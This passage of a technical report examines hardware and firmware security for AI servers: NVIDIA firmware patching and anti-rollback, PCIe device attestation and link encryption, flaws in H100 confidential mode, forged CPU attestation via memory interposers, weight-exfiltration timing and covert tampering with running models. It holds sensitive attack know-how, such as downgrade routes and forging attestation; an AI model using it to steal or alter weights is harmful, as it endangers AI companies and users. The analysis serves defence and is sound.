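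Releasing a fix before disclosing the flaw helps operators who install every recommended update, because they are protected before attackers read about it. It does little for operators who choose updates by CVE score. CVE-2025-23350 had no public score for nine months, and the only warning was a general phrase in the release notes.

The delay also gives skilled attackers time to find the flaw by comparing the old and new firmware. The ConnectX-5 release would be especially well suited to this comparison because NVIDIA (2025) lists no ordinary bug fixes in it, so most of the meaningful differences from the previous version should concern security. For the ConnectX-7 release, NVIDIA (2025) lists only one ordinary fix, for a problem with management commands.

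The comparison could still be laborious, because "hardening" might cover dozens of changes and recompiling firmware can move code around without changing what it does. There is no public evidence that anyone found the flaw this way. But the attackers most likely to succeed are well-funded intelligence agencies, which are also the most serious threat to model weights. NVIDIA's silence therefore protects least against these agencies, and operators should treat any release that mentions "security hardening" as a security update.

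### How anti-rollback works

Anti-rollback compares the security version in a firmware image with the minimum stored on the device. The vendor puts the security version in each image, where the signature protects it from changes. The device can run an image whose security version is at or above the minimum.

The minimum firmware version a device will accept must be stored where an attacker can't lower it. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, which covers its Jetson Orin computers for robots and other devices, describes the usual solution of storing it in fuses on the chip. Software can burn a fuse to change a bit from 0 to 1, but nothing can change it back. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback* describes a similar design in which the chip's permanent start-up code reads the minimum from memory that can be written only once.

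The security version is separate from the ordinary version number. A vendor can publish several releases with the same security version and raise it only after fixing a serious flaw. NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, which covers automotive products, says the company may raise the security version depending on how critical a flaw is. These chips have two sets of fuses, and the minimum security version is the sum of both. NVIDIA burns one set in the factory, and software can't change it. The maker of the finished product controls the other and can use it to raise the minimum on chips already in use.

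Suppose a provider rents out a bare-metal server whose network card runs firmware release 11, which has security version 4. Release 10 had security version 3 and a bug that let root on the host run code on the card. The tenant, who has root, tries to reinstall release 10 to exploit the bug.

| Card's protection | Decision about release 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check only | Accepts it, because NVIDIA signed it | The tenant can exploit the old bug |
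| Anti-rollback with a minimum of 3 | Accepts it, because 3 is not below 3 | The tenant can exploit the old bug |
| Anti-rollback with a minimum of 4 | Rejects it, because 3 is below 4 | The tenant needs a bug in release 11 |

A card with a minimum firmware version of 3 has a working anti-rollback mechanism, but it still accepts the vulnerable firmware because nobody raised the minimum when the provider installed the fix. Buyers therefore need to ask both whether the device supports anti-rollback and when the vendor raises the minimum.

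The device should make the comparison at every boot as well as during updates, because someone with a flash programmer could write release 10 directly to the chip.

### Which NVIDIA devices enforce it

NVIDIA's public documents give an incomplete answer.

The best evidence of rollback protection on GPUs comes from Hopper, whose firmware package can't be returned from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1. This shows that NVIDIA has raised the minimum allowed version at least once. The company apparently hasn't published a schedule for increases or explained which flaws justify one. There also seems to be no comparable public statement about Blackwell GPUs, although they may well have the same protection.

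**ConnectX cards.** NVIDIA's release notes show that it didn't block downgrades to firmware vulnerable to CVE-2025-23350. For the fixed ConnectX-7 release, 28.46.3048, NVIDIA (2025) lists 28.46.1006 and 28.45.1200 as versions that customers can "downgrade to", and both are vulnerable. On the 2024 LTS branch, NVIDIA likewise allows a downgrade from the fixed version to 28.43.3608 or 28.43.2566. The cards may still block rollback below some older version, and NVIDIA may have raised that minimum in later releases. But an attacker who could install signed firmware on one of these cards could apparently have undone the September 2025 fix.

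According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, secured BlueField DPUs store a hash of the trusted public key in fuses, so an attacker can't substitute a different key. The hash doesn't by itself stop a card from accepting old firmware that NVIDIA signed. NVIDIA apparently hasn't published a minimum firmware version for these cards or a policy for raising one.

An operator could test rollback protection by trying to install an older signed release on a spare device. A refusal would show that some protection exists, but the check might be in the update tool rather than the device, like the model checks that hobbyists removed from NVFlash. The result would also apply only to the releases tested.

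### The cost of preventing a return

Operators sometimes have good reasons to reinstall older firmware. NVIDIA found a rare PCIe failure after a power cycle in version 28.42.1000 and fixed it in 28.43.3608, according to its release notes. An operator whose cards began failing this way would want to reinstall the previous release immediately. If the minimum version the cards accept had since been raised above that release, the operator would have to tolerate the failures until NVIDIA released a fix.

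A security patch can cause new problems. NVIDIA reports that patches to iperf3, a network testing program on BlueField cards, may reduce the measured bandwidth for one type of traffic by up to 25%. One workaround it suggests is to downgrade to an unpatched version. Downgrading a testing program is probably a small risk, but the same approach could be dangerous for a card's firmware.

Spare parts also cause problems. A replacement GPU board that arrives with Hopper package 1.8.0 can't run 1.7.1, so an operator that has standardised on 1.7.1 has to update the other servers, keep a mixed fleet or send the board back. A card that has been in storage since before a fix still has a low minimum firmware version in its fuses, so it will accept vulnerable firmware until someone updates it.

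Many devices keep a second copy of their firmware in case an update fails. If a device raises its minimum allowed version before the new image has started successfully, it may reject the older backup and be unable to start. A safer procedure is to install the new firmware, start it, replace the backup and only then raise the minimum. Burning a fuse is permanent, so each device has a limited number of increases, which is another reason for vendors to reserve them for serious flaws.

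An operator can reduce most of these drawbacks if it can install new firmware without also raising the minimum allowed version. It could run a new release on a small part of the fleet for a few weeks, extend it to the rest, and block rollback once it is confident in the release. Microchip's design allows this because the customer writes the new minimum. For the Hopper package, NVIDIA describes the restriction as a consequence of having version 1.8.0 installed, so an operator probably has to do all its testing on servers that can no longer return to earlier firmware.

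Waiting to raise the minimum firmware version is riskier for a provider that rents out bare-metal servers, because every tenant has enough access to attempt a downgrade. Until the provider raises the minimum, it has to either block tenants from writing to flash or reinstall the current firmware between rentals.

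## Device authentication and link encryption with SPDM, IDE and TDISP

A customer who rents a server can't see whether the provider has installed a firmware fix or blocked rollback. Three standards let the customer's own software check a device before trusting it with data:

- SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) identifies the device, reports its firmware and sets up encryption keys.
- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts and authenticates traffic on the PCIe link.
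- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) locks the device's configuration and then lets it reach protected memory.

The protected memory belongs to a confidential virtual machine, which relies on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to keep its data from the hypervisor. The CPU encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an early version of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). Devices normally can't read that memory, so the virtual machine encrypts its network traffic and disk contents itself and puts the result in ordinary memory for them to collect. A network card with hostile firmware can therefore read only ciphertext. This works for network cards and drives because they only move data, but a GPU needs the plaintext.

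### Attaching a GPU step by step

Suppose a provider attaches a GPU to a confidential virtual machine on a server that supports all three standards. The virtual machine can't trust the hypervisor, so it works through a trusted component on the CPU side called the TEE security manager. On Intel servers, this is firmware that runs on the CPU itself, according to *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026). A matching component inside the GPU, the device security manager, answers the TEE security manager's requests.

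1. The security manager requests the GPU's certificates over SPDM and checks that they come from the manufacturer. The GPU signs a fresh random number to prove that it holds the matching private key.
2. The GPU sends signed measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings.
3. The two sides agree on secret keys and use the resulting encrypted session to set up the keys for IDE.
4. IDE hardware at each end of the link encrypts the packets it sends and checks the packets it receives for tampering.
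5. Under TDISP, the GPU locks its configuration, including the address windows that the hypervisor normally controls.
6. The virtual machine examines the certificates, the measurements and the locked configuration.
7. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the GPU enters TDISP's RUN state. The IOMMU then lets it read and write the virtual machine's private memory.

The developer Williams writes in a note to the Linux source code that the hypervisor requests link encryption and assigns the device, while the confidential virtual machine validates the device and moves it to the RUN state.

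The GPU has to lock its configuration before the virtual machine checks it. Otherwise the hypervisor could change the configuration between the check and the first transfer. *coco/TSM*, a set of Linux patches for Arm's confidential virtual machines, follows this order and turns on DMA only after attestation succeeds.

IDE also makes it harder for a hostile card to send requests under the GPU's identifier, because the card would need the keys for the GPU's encrypted traffic as well.

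### How an H100 proves its identity

NVIDIA's H100 uses SPDM for attestation, but its confidential mode doesn't use IDE or TDISP. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine opens the SPDM session, and the GSP responds.

Gu and colleagues reconstructed how a verifier checks the GPU's attestation report. The GPU signs the report with a key that a chain of five certificates links to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies two of the certificates, and the driver supplies the other three, including NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

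The report contains 64 measurement records. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct values for those versions and compares the measurements with that list. The GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match. If every check succeeds, the user can set the GPU to accept work.

NVIDIA supplies the root certificate, revocation status and reference values used in attestation. Attestation therefore protects a customer from the cloud provider, but not from an attacker inside NVIDIA who could sign firmware and publish matching reference values.

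Matching measurements show which firmware the GPU started, but they don't show that this firmware still controls the GPU. An attacker who exploits a bug after startup leaves the measured image unchanged, so a new report can look the same as the old one.

### Shared buffers and direct access

In confidential mode, an H100 can set aside about 90% of its memory as a protected region that the host can't reach through the PCIe windows. Data enters the region through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in ordinary host memory:

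1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in the buffer.
2. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the data by DMA.
3. The copy engine checks and decrypts the data, and stores it in the protected region.

Results return the same way under a different key. The SPDM session provides 44 keys, 32 of them for the copy engines. The encryption depends on a counter, so the host can't replay an old message. The GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory, because NVIDIA considers an attack inside the chip package impractical.

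With IDE and TDISP, the GPU would access the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware would encrypt everything on the link. This would avoid the extra copy and the work of encrypting in software. Programmers would also no longer have to decide which data needs encryption. Gu and colleagues think programmers could easily miss something when making that decision.

Direct memory access through TDISP makes a compromised GPU more dangerous to the virtual machine. With staging buffers, hostile GPU firmware gets only the data that the virtual machine sends it. With TDISP, it could read any private memory that the IOMMU lets the GPU reach, which might include passwords or other customers' prompts. A cautious customer would give the GPU access only to the pages it needs.

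### Weaknesses in NVIDIA's confidential mode

Gu and colleagues tested how well the H100 protects data in practice. They recorded the NVIDIA driver's communication with the GPU and replaced a standard encryption library with a version that logged each use.

In one experiment, researchers imitated a hostile host by reading the GPU's entire 16 MB control register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 locations), and 99.78% returned zero. In their slides, Gu and colleagues describe this as hiding 99.78% of the registers, which slightly overstates the effect because about 12% of the reads also returned zero in normal mode. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1,042 exposed ones are harmless.

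The researchers then examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | Weakness | What a hostile host might do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Unencrypted headers and queue pointers | Identify some commands; repeat, reorder or drop them |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Larger transfers take longer | Estimate the size of a transfer |
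| Reports of GPU memory faults | One visible pointer | See when a fault occurs |
| Management of memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Unprotected queue pointers in the set-up channel | Redirect the queue, though SEC2 should reject altered commands |
| Erasing GPU memory | Readable commands and unprotected completion signals | Watch the erasure or falsify its completion signal |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

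The most serious weakness is probably in the GSP's command queue. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the surrounding queue information readable. A table in host memory lists where the queue's parts are, and its first entry is its own address, so the host can find the table by searching for a page that contains that page's address. The host could then alter the pointers that determine which command comes next, but changing the commands themselves would fail the integrity check.

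For the timing test, the researchers recorded all 4,394 transfers through the GSP during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

None of the experiments exposed a customer's weights or prompts. But weights travel through CUDA, whose most important parts are closed source, so the researchers could only infer how it protects them. They saw CUDA obtain encryption keys for its transfers, which suggests that it encrypts those transfers. They conclude in their slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

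Gu and colleagues recommended encrypting the queue information and making transfer times less revealing. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't mention a reply, and NVIDIA apparently hasn't published one. Newer drivers have separate keys for the commands that erase memory, whereas older drivers reused a key from another channel. It's unclear whether NVIDIA made this change because of the research.

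### Support in late 2026

No vendor appears to have publicly documented a GPU server that uses SPDM, IDE and TDISP together in production. Some of the necessary support exists, but the CPU, the device, the hypervisor and the guest operating system must all support the combination.

Among CPU makers, Intel calls its version of the scheme TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. When Intel announced hardware support for TDX Connect in Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, it noted that customers would still need suitable devices and host software. In December 2025, it expected the first production release to come with version 2.1 of its TDX firmware (Intel, 2025). AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) lists the EPYC 9005 series among the processors that flaws in IDE may affect, which implies that the series includes IDE.

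Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added link encryption for SEV-TIO. In describing the change, Torvalds, who leads Linux development, mentions only "skeleton support" for key TDISP operations. Kardashevskiy submitted patches for AMD's TDISP stage the same month (*PCI/TSM*). For Intel, Xu submitted 31 patches in March that covered link encryption but not the later stages (*PCI/TSM*, 2026). A cloud provider with its own version of Linux could be further ahead.

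**GPUs.** NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell describes direct access using TDISP and IDE as well as bounce buffers. But in August 2025 NVIDIA listed only bounce-buffer configurations for single confidential GPUs, including the Blackwell B200. Gu and colleagues found that this was still true of the 590 driver. The release notes for a later driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, still mention "bounce-buffer CC modes", though this doesn't rule out other modes. No public documentation seems to describe an AMD GPU with the full chain.

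Apparently no vendor has documented a network card with the full chain of SPDM, IDE and TDISP either. A confidential virtual machine therefore has to treat its card as untrusted and encrypt data before the card receives it. This largely rules out letting the card write plaintext weights straight into a GPU's protected memory, which would be faster.

Hopper's confidential mode is less demanding. For the version that protects eight GPUs together, NVIDIA lists two generations each of AMD EPYC and Intel Xeon processors, all of which support confidential virtual machines.

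TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's Vera CPU supports confidential computing across the CPU and GPU, which the earlier Grace CPU did not. Vera connects to GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link that PCIe IDE doesn't cover, so NVIDIA needs equivalent protection there and may implement it differently.

### Three flaws in the IDE specification

On 9 December 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which helps vendors disclose security flaws, published three flaws in IDE. According to The Hacker News (2025), four Intel employees discovered them. The flaws were in the specification, so a product that followed the standard could still be vulnerable.

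| Flaw | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612, Forbidden IDE Reordering | The receiver may not notice that an attacker has changed the order of encrypted packets | The receiver uses out-of-date data |
| CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection | A request times out, and a new request reuses its tag before the old answer arrives | The receiver takes the old answer for the new one |
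| CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection | A delayed write remains on the link when the device moves to another virtual machine | The old write takes effect in the new virtual machine |

Without revealing the encryption keys, the flaws let an attacker reorder, delay or redirect packets that the link has already protected. For example, a driver might write new data and then a signal that the data is ready. If the signal arrives first, the GPU could process the buffer's old contents.

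CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) says that an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface to exploit the flaws. Intel describes the attacker as privileged software on the host, so attacks on its processors may not require physical access. Intel and AMD both score each flaw 1.8 out of 10 under the latest version of CVSS.

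That score is low partly because the attacker needs high privileges. But confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from such an attacker, so the score understates how much the flaws matter to them. The attacks are complex, however, and few customers can have been exposed because Intel had not yet made its first production release of TDX Connect.

CERT/CC lists Intel and AMD as affected, and NVIDIA, Dell and two others as unaffected. The status of the other 19 of the 25 organisations on its list is unknown. NVIDIA gave no explanation. Its design may avoid the flaws, or its products may not yet have depended on IDE.

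PCI-SIG, the industry group that publishes the PCIe standard, has issued corrections that manufacturers have to add to their hardware and firmware. CERT/CC warns that operating systems may not be able to detect the attacks, because IDE works below the operating system.

### TEE.fail and forged attestation

Attestation also depends on the CPU keeping its signing keys secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extracted such a key from an Intel server by recording traffic between the CPU and its memory. The work became public in October 2025.

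The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and the motherboard. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the CPU's encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When the CPU signs an attestation message, a secret number determines which table entries it reads. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry, watched which ones the CPU read, and recovered the key from a single signature.

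The attack also requires control of the server's operating system. The interposer could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so the researchers modified the kernel to put the relevant data on that channel. They also had to force the data out of the CPU's cache and pause the protected software at the right moments.

An attacker who has the key can sign false reports for unprotected software running on any machine. Intel's checks rated the server the key came from as fully up to date, so a customer would have had no warning.

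Chuang and colleagues then defeated a system that also checked NVIDIA GPUs. Phala Network's dstack, a tool for running programs in confidential virtual machines, accepted a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. Without breaking the GPU or forging its signature, the researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application with no protection. The GPU's report didn't prove that the GPU was connected to the customer's virtual machine, and the forged CPU report concealed that it wasn't.

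An attacker who has the CPU's signing key can forge the confidential virtual machine's report, even if a customer asks for that report to include the GPU's identity as a stronger link between the two reports. IDE and TDISP wouldn't help either, because the leak is on the memory bus and the false report comes from the CPU side.

Intel (2025) considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD does too, and for that reason plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), although the researchers also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing CPUs with an update.

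The remaining defence is knowing where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify a server's location or accept only specific CPUs in buildings they trust. For an AI company with its own guarded data centre, the main risk is a worker who can open a server. The risk is much greater for a company that trusts an unfamiliar provider with its model because the provider's attestation report looks valid.

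### Altered firmware, exploited firmware and a tapped link

The table covers a customer's confidential virtual machine using a GPU that supports all three standards. It shows how each standard helps if an attacker alters the firmware, exploits a bug in it or taps the PCIe link.

| Attack | SPDM | IDE | TDISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU starts altered firmware | Detects it, if the code that takes the measurements is intact | Doesn't help | Denies access to private memory when the virtual machine rejects the GPU |
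| An attacker exploits a bug in genuine firmware | Shows the firmware version, but not the later takeover | Doesn't help | Leaves the compromised GPU with its existing access |
| An attacker taps the PCIe link | Sets up keys that the attacker can't learn | Hides the contents and detects most tampering | Doesn't help directly |

The GPU's secure boot, which starts with the FSP, should reject altered firmware before attestation is needed. If it doesn't, the firmware's hash won't match NVIDIA's reference value, and the virtual machine can refuse to send any data. An attacker who controlled the code that takes or signs the measurements could report the expected hash instead. Attestation also fails to protect the customer if their software never requests the report or ignores a mismatch.

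Genuine firmware with an exploitable bug still produces matching measurements, because nobody has changed the image. For example, NVIDIA disclosed the ConnectX command flaw CVE-2025-23350 nine months after fixing it. During that time, a customer who accepted any firmware version with a valid reference value could have approved a vulnerable network card. Once a flaw is public, the customer can require a newer version, but this doesn't protect against flaws that only an attacker knows.

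After an attacker takes over a device, IDE encrypts the attacker's requests just as it does legitimate ones. TDISP and the IOMMU should still keep the device out of other customers' private memory. Resetting the device and attesting it again may remove an attacker whose code is only in the device's working memory, but the attacker can return by exploiting the same bug.

With IDE, someone who attaches an analyser to the PCIe link can see the timing and amount of traffic but not its contents. The integrity check detects tampering, except for the reordering and redirection that the December 2025 flaws allow. On an H100 with staging buffers, the same person could also read the unencrypted queue information that Gu and colleagues found.

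Hostile firmware in a PCIe switch can intercept traffic much as a physical tap can. This matters for the DGX B300, where traffic between the host and a GPU probably passes through a ConnectX-8 card. IDE can either keep packets encrypted all the way through a switch or encrypt each link separately. A customer who doesn't trust the card needs end-to-end encryption, because with per-link encryption the card's switch decrypts every packet before forwarding it.

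## What device compromise means for model weights

Link encryption protects model weights while they cross PCIe, but the GPU has to decrypt them before it can use them. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on encrypted data, but according to an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, it is not yet fast enough for running large models. A server that runs a frontier model therefore always holds the weights unencrypted somewhere.

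### Where the weights are unencrypted

If a company encrypts its weights in storage but runs the model on GPU servers without confidential computing, several devices could read or change the weights on their way to the GPU and after they arrive.

| Place | When the weights are unencrypted there | Compromised devices that could read or change them |
|---|---|---|
| Network link from storage | If the storage server sends plaintext | Network cards, DPUs and switches along the route |
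| Network card or DPU | If the storage server sends plaintext, or the card decrypts the traffic | That card |
| Host memory | If the CPU decrypts the weights or uses a bounce buffer | Any device that the IOMMU allows to reach those pages; almost any PCIe device if the IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode |
| PCIe link to the GPU | While the weights are loading | PCIe switches, or a ConnectX-8 card that acts as one |
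| GPU memory | For as long as the model is running | The GPU; PCIe devices that can reach its memory windows; perhaps other GPUs in the same NVLink partition |
| NVLink | When GPUs send weights to each other, as in some training methods | NVSwitches and the GPUs at both ends |

GPU memory is the most exposed of these places because the weights may stay there for weeks, whereas loading them takes seconds or minutes. An implant that can reach GPU memory can copy the weights at any time while they are there, but a network card implant that can only monitor traffic has to be active when the model loads.

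A DGX B300 has about 2.3 TB of GPU memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. One compromised server may therefore hold a complete copy of the weights. If the operator divides such a model evenly among the server's eight GPUs, each holds 125 GB, and an attacker who controls one GPU would need to reach the others over NVLink or PCIe to get the rest.

Confidential computing removes many devices from the last column, but not the GPU itself.

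### How long theft takes

Anthropic's paper puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the time to copy them.

| Outgoing speed | 1 trillion parameters | 3 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, the top speed of a ConnectX-7 card | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
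| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days | 28 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 278 days |

An attacker could halve these times by rounding each parameter to half a byte before sending it, at some cost to the model's quality.

Stealing the weights at 1 Mb/s would give the company three months to notice, whereas at 400 Gb/s the theft would be over before anyone could read an alert. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND says that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent, and recommends hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data.

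A limit on outbound traffic has to be high enough to let the model's answers through. A cluster that produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each, needs about 3.2 Mb/s. An attacker who took over all of that capacity could copy 1 TB in 29 days, but users would stop getting answers. Using only 1% of it to avoid notice would take almost eight years. A cluster that produces video needs a much higher limit, which would protect the weights less.

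The limit also has to apply to the site's combined outbound traffic. If each of 1,000 servers may send 1 Mb/s, an attacker who controls all of them can send 1 Gb/s and finish sending the weights in 2.2 hours. The management network needs a limit too, since an intruder could send data out through a BMC. Network limits don't prevent physical theft, such as a worker carrying out a drive.

Small secrets can still get out. A 256-bit encryption key takes a fraction of a millisecond to send at 1 Mb/s. If the attacker can get an encrypted copy of the weights from a poorly protected backup, the key is all they need from the server. Research ideas can also be small enough to leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

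### When the compromised card enforces the limit

A BlueField DPU controls its host's traffic, so it could enforce the limit on outbound traffic. However, an attacker who took over the DPU could ignore the limit and report false traffic figures. The host would have no way to check them, because everything it sends passes through the same card.

It is safer to limit outgoing data with a separate device at the edge of the cluster than with the network cards themselves. The device should run different firmware from the cards, do very little besides counting and forwarding data, and accept no commands from the cluster. A compromised card could still send data at full speed, but the edge device would discard anything over the limit and raise an alarm. The company could also compare the edge device's count of outgoing data with the cards' own figures. A card that reported much less than it had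 sent would probably be faulty or compromised.

An attacker might also compromise the edge device's firmware. One protection is to route traffic through a link with hardware that can't carry more than, say, 10 Mb/s. Sending a terabyte through it would then take more than nine days, even if the attacker changed the firmware. RAND's recommendations for resisting attacks by states include specialised hardware for every external interface and hardware protection for monitoring logs, so an intruder couldn't erase the evidence.

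### Altering a running model

Limits on outgoing data do not stop an attacker from changing the model, because the change is incoming and can be tiny. The GPUHammer researchers caused a large loss of accuracy by flipping one bit in the exponent of a single weight, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The exponent sets a number's scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping its highest bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655, which overwhelms the other values in the calculation.

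Damage like that is easy to notice. On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a study of subtler changes. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes it as a joint demonstration with NVIDIA of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two results:

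- After the researchers altered its weights remotely, a model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan.
- An altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care immediately.

Eclypsium said an attacker could make such changes in under a minute without users noticing. That estimate presumably excludes the time needed to break in.

The study assumed that the attacker already had extensive access. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes its premise that a "sufficiently privileged component" can change the model in host or GPU memory after the usual checks. Eclypsium calls the difference between the model that passed the checks and the one that answers users an "integrity gap". The attacker could alter the system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its model) as well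 as the weights.

The account of the study doesn't identify the component that the researchers compromised. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that many layers control a running model, including firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices, and that the host is the easiest target. The study is therefore good evidence of what an attacker with privileged access could do to a model, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could get that access through GPU or network card firmware.

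Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells firmware monitoring. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that compares a server's firmware with a database of more than 15 million known good images. That comparison would not reveal an intruder who altered the weights from the host's operating system and left the firmware alone. The two partners were already connected, because Eclypsium had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups the previous December (Eclypsium, 2025). However, 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and NVIDIA had little reason to exaggerate an attack on its own platform.

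NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. However, many operators of bare-metal AI servers relax these protections for speed, and without confidential computing, the protections don't stop an intruder with root on the host.

The most worrying use of this attack may be on models that write software. In a report quoted by Geller, Eclypsium suggests that a subtle change could make a model weaken certificate checks or choose an unsafe software library. One altered model could introduce flaws into many companies' products.

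However, an attacker would need to know which weights to change. That is much easier with a copy of the model to experiment on, so an attacker targeting a closed frontier model might have to steal the weights first. Altering the system prompt requires no such preparation, but a change to plain text is also easier to find.

Reloading clean weights from storage removes a change that exists only in GPU memory, but an attacker who still controls the component that made the change can make it again. A change made during training is more serious, because the company may save it as part of the finished model.

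Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, concludes that companies can't vouch for a model's integrity unless they can also vouch for the chips it runs on. Still, a company can check the weights repeatedly while the model runs. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have a memory bandwidth of about 8 TB/s, according to VentureBeat, so a GPU could read its 125 GB share of the weights in about 16 milliseconds. Calculating a hash would take longer but could be practical every few minutes. However, a compromised GPU might return the expected hash even if the weights had changed. A company can avoid relying on any one machine by sending the same questions to several servers and comparing the answers, although this would miss a change that affected only the answers to other questions.

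### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the usual reference for how much security a company's weights need. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They defined five security levels (SLs), each of which addresses a more capable attacker than the one below it and includes all the lower levels' measures.

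| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that bear on devices |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hardware with a root of trust that blocks malicious code |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts | Encryption in transit; frequent software updates |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult; frequent checks against a known good configuration |
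| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing when available; source-code audits of hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The SL4 measures, plus additional ones |

Much of the firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs is closed source, so an AI company can't perform SL4's source-code audits on it without NVIDIA's cooperation.

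RAND considered only the theft of models, not their integrity. A company could therefore follow RAND's recommendations closely and still be poorly prepared for an attack like Eclypsium's.

RAND's report includes a benchmark for SL5, and researchers have since begun a separate standard for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of that standard, covers AI data centres and describes attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art". If that is accurate, the lack of public attacks on current GPU firmware does little to show that it is secure at SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the level, which suggests that AI companies won't get there soon on their own.

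### The dispute over priority

Security specialists disagree about how much of a company's effort should go into firmware. One view is that attackers have cheaper options, so firmware matters only against the most capable states. Much of RAND's evidence supports this:

- The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.
- A USB cable that costs $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.
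- For companies at SL2, RAND gives priority to the most common attacks, through measures such as email security, password policies and multifactor authentication.
- RAND judged eight of the 38 methods to be feasible only for state-level attackers.

Weights have also been kept in places that are easier to reach than GPU memory. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected this to become less common. An attacker could steal those copies without compromising GPU firmware. The NHN Cloud intruders also got in through a driver on the host rather than through firmware.

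The opposing view is that an implant below the operating system can defeat the other controls. One of NVIDIA's own security teams found direct evidence of this when it broke into a server's BMC. The BMC could write to the flash chip holding the host's start-up settings, and the team used this to turn off Secure Boot. An owner who then reinstalled the operating system might not notice that the host no longer checked its boot software. This example involved a BMC, so it doesn't show that a GPU or network card could do the same.

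The cost argument is also weaker when the attacker is a state. RAND notes that a state can reuse an attack for much less than it cost to develop. For an organisation like the Equation Group, a firmware implant may be cheaper than recruiting an employee and less likely to expose the operation. RAND also warns that most advanced intruders remain undetected for years, so public cases show only part of what states do.

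AI companies appear to take device security seriously. OpenAI's list of six security measures, which Eclypsium reproduces, starts with trusted computing for AI accelerators. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference addresses the same problem. These documents describe what the companies think they need, which may be much more than they have installed.

Both sides are partly right, because they are often describing different stages of the same attack. The attacker gets in through stolen credentials or an ordinary software flaw, then uses a firmware implant to keep access. An attacker who wants only one copy of the weights and has a fast connection doesn't need the implant, since root on the host is enough and the copy takes minutes or hours.

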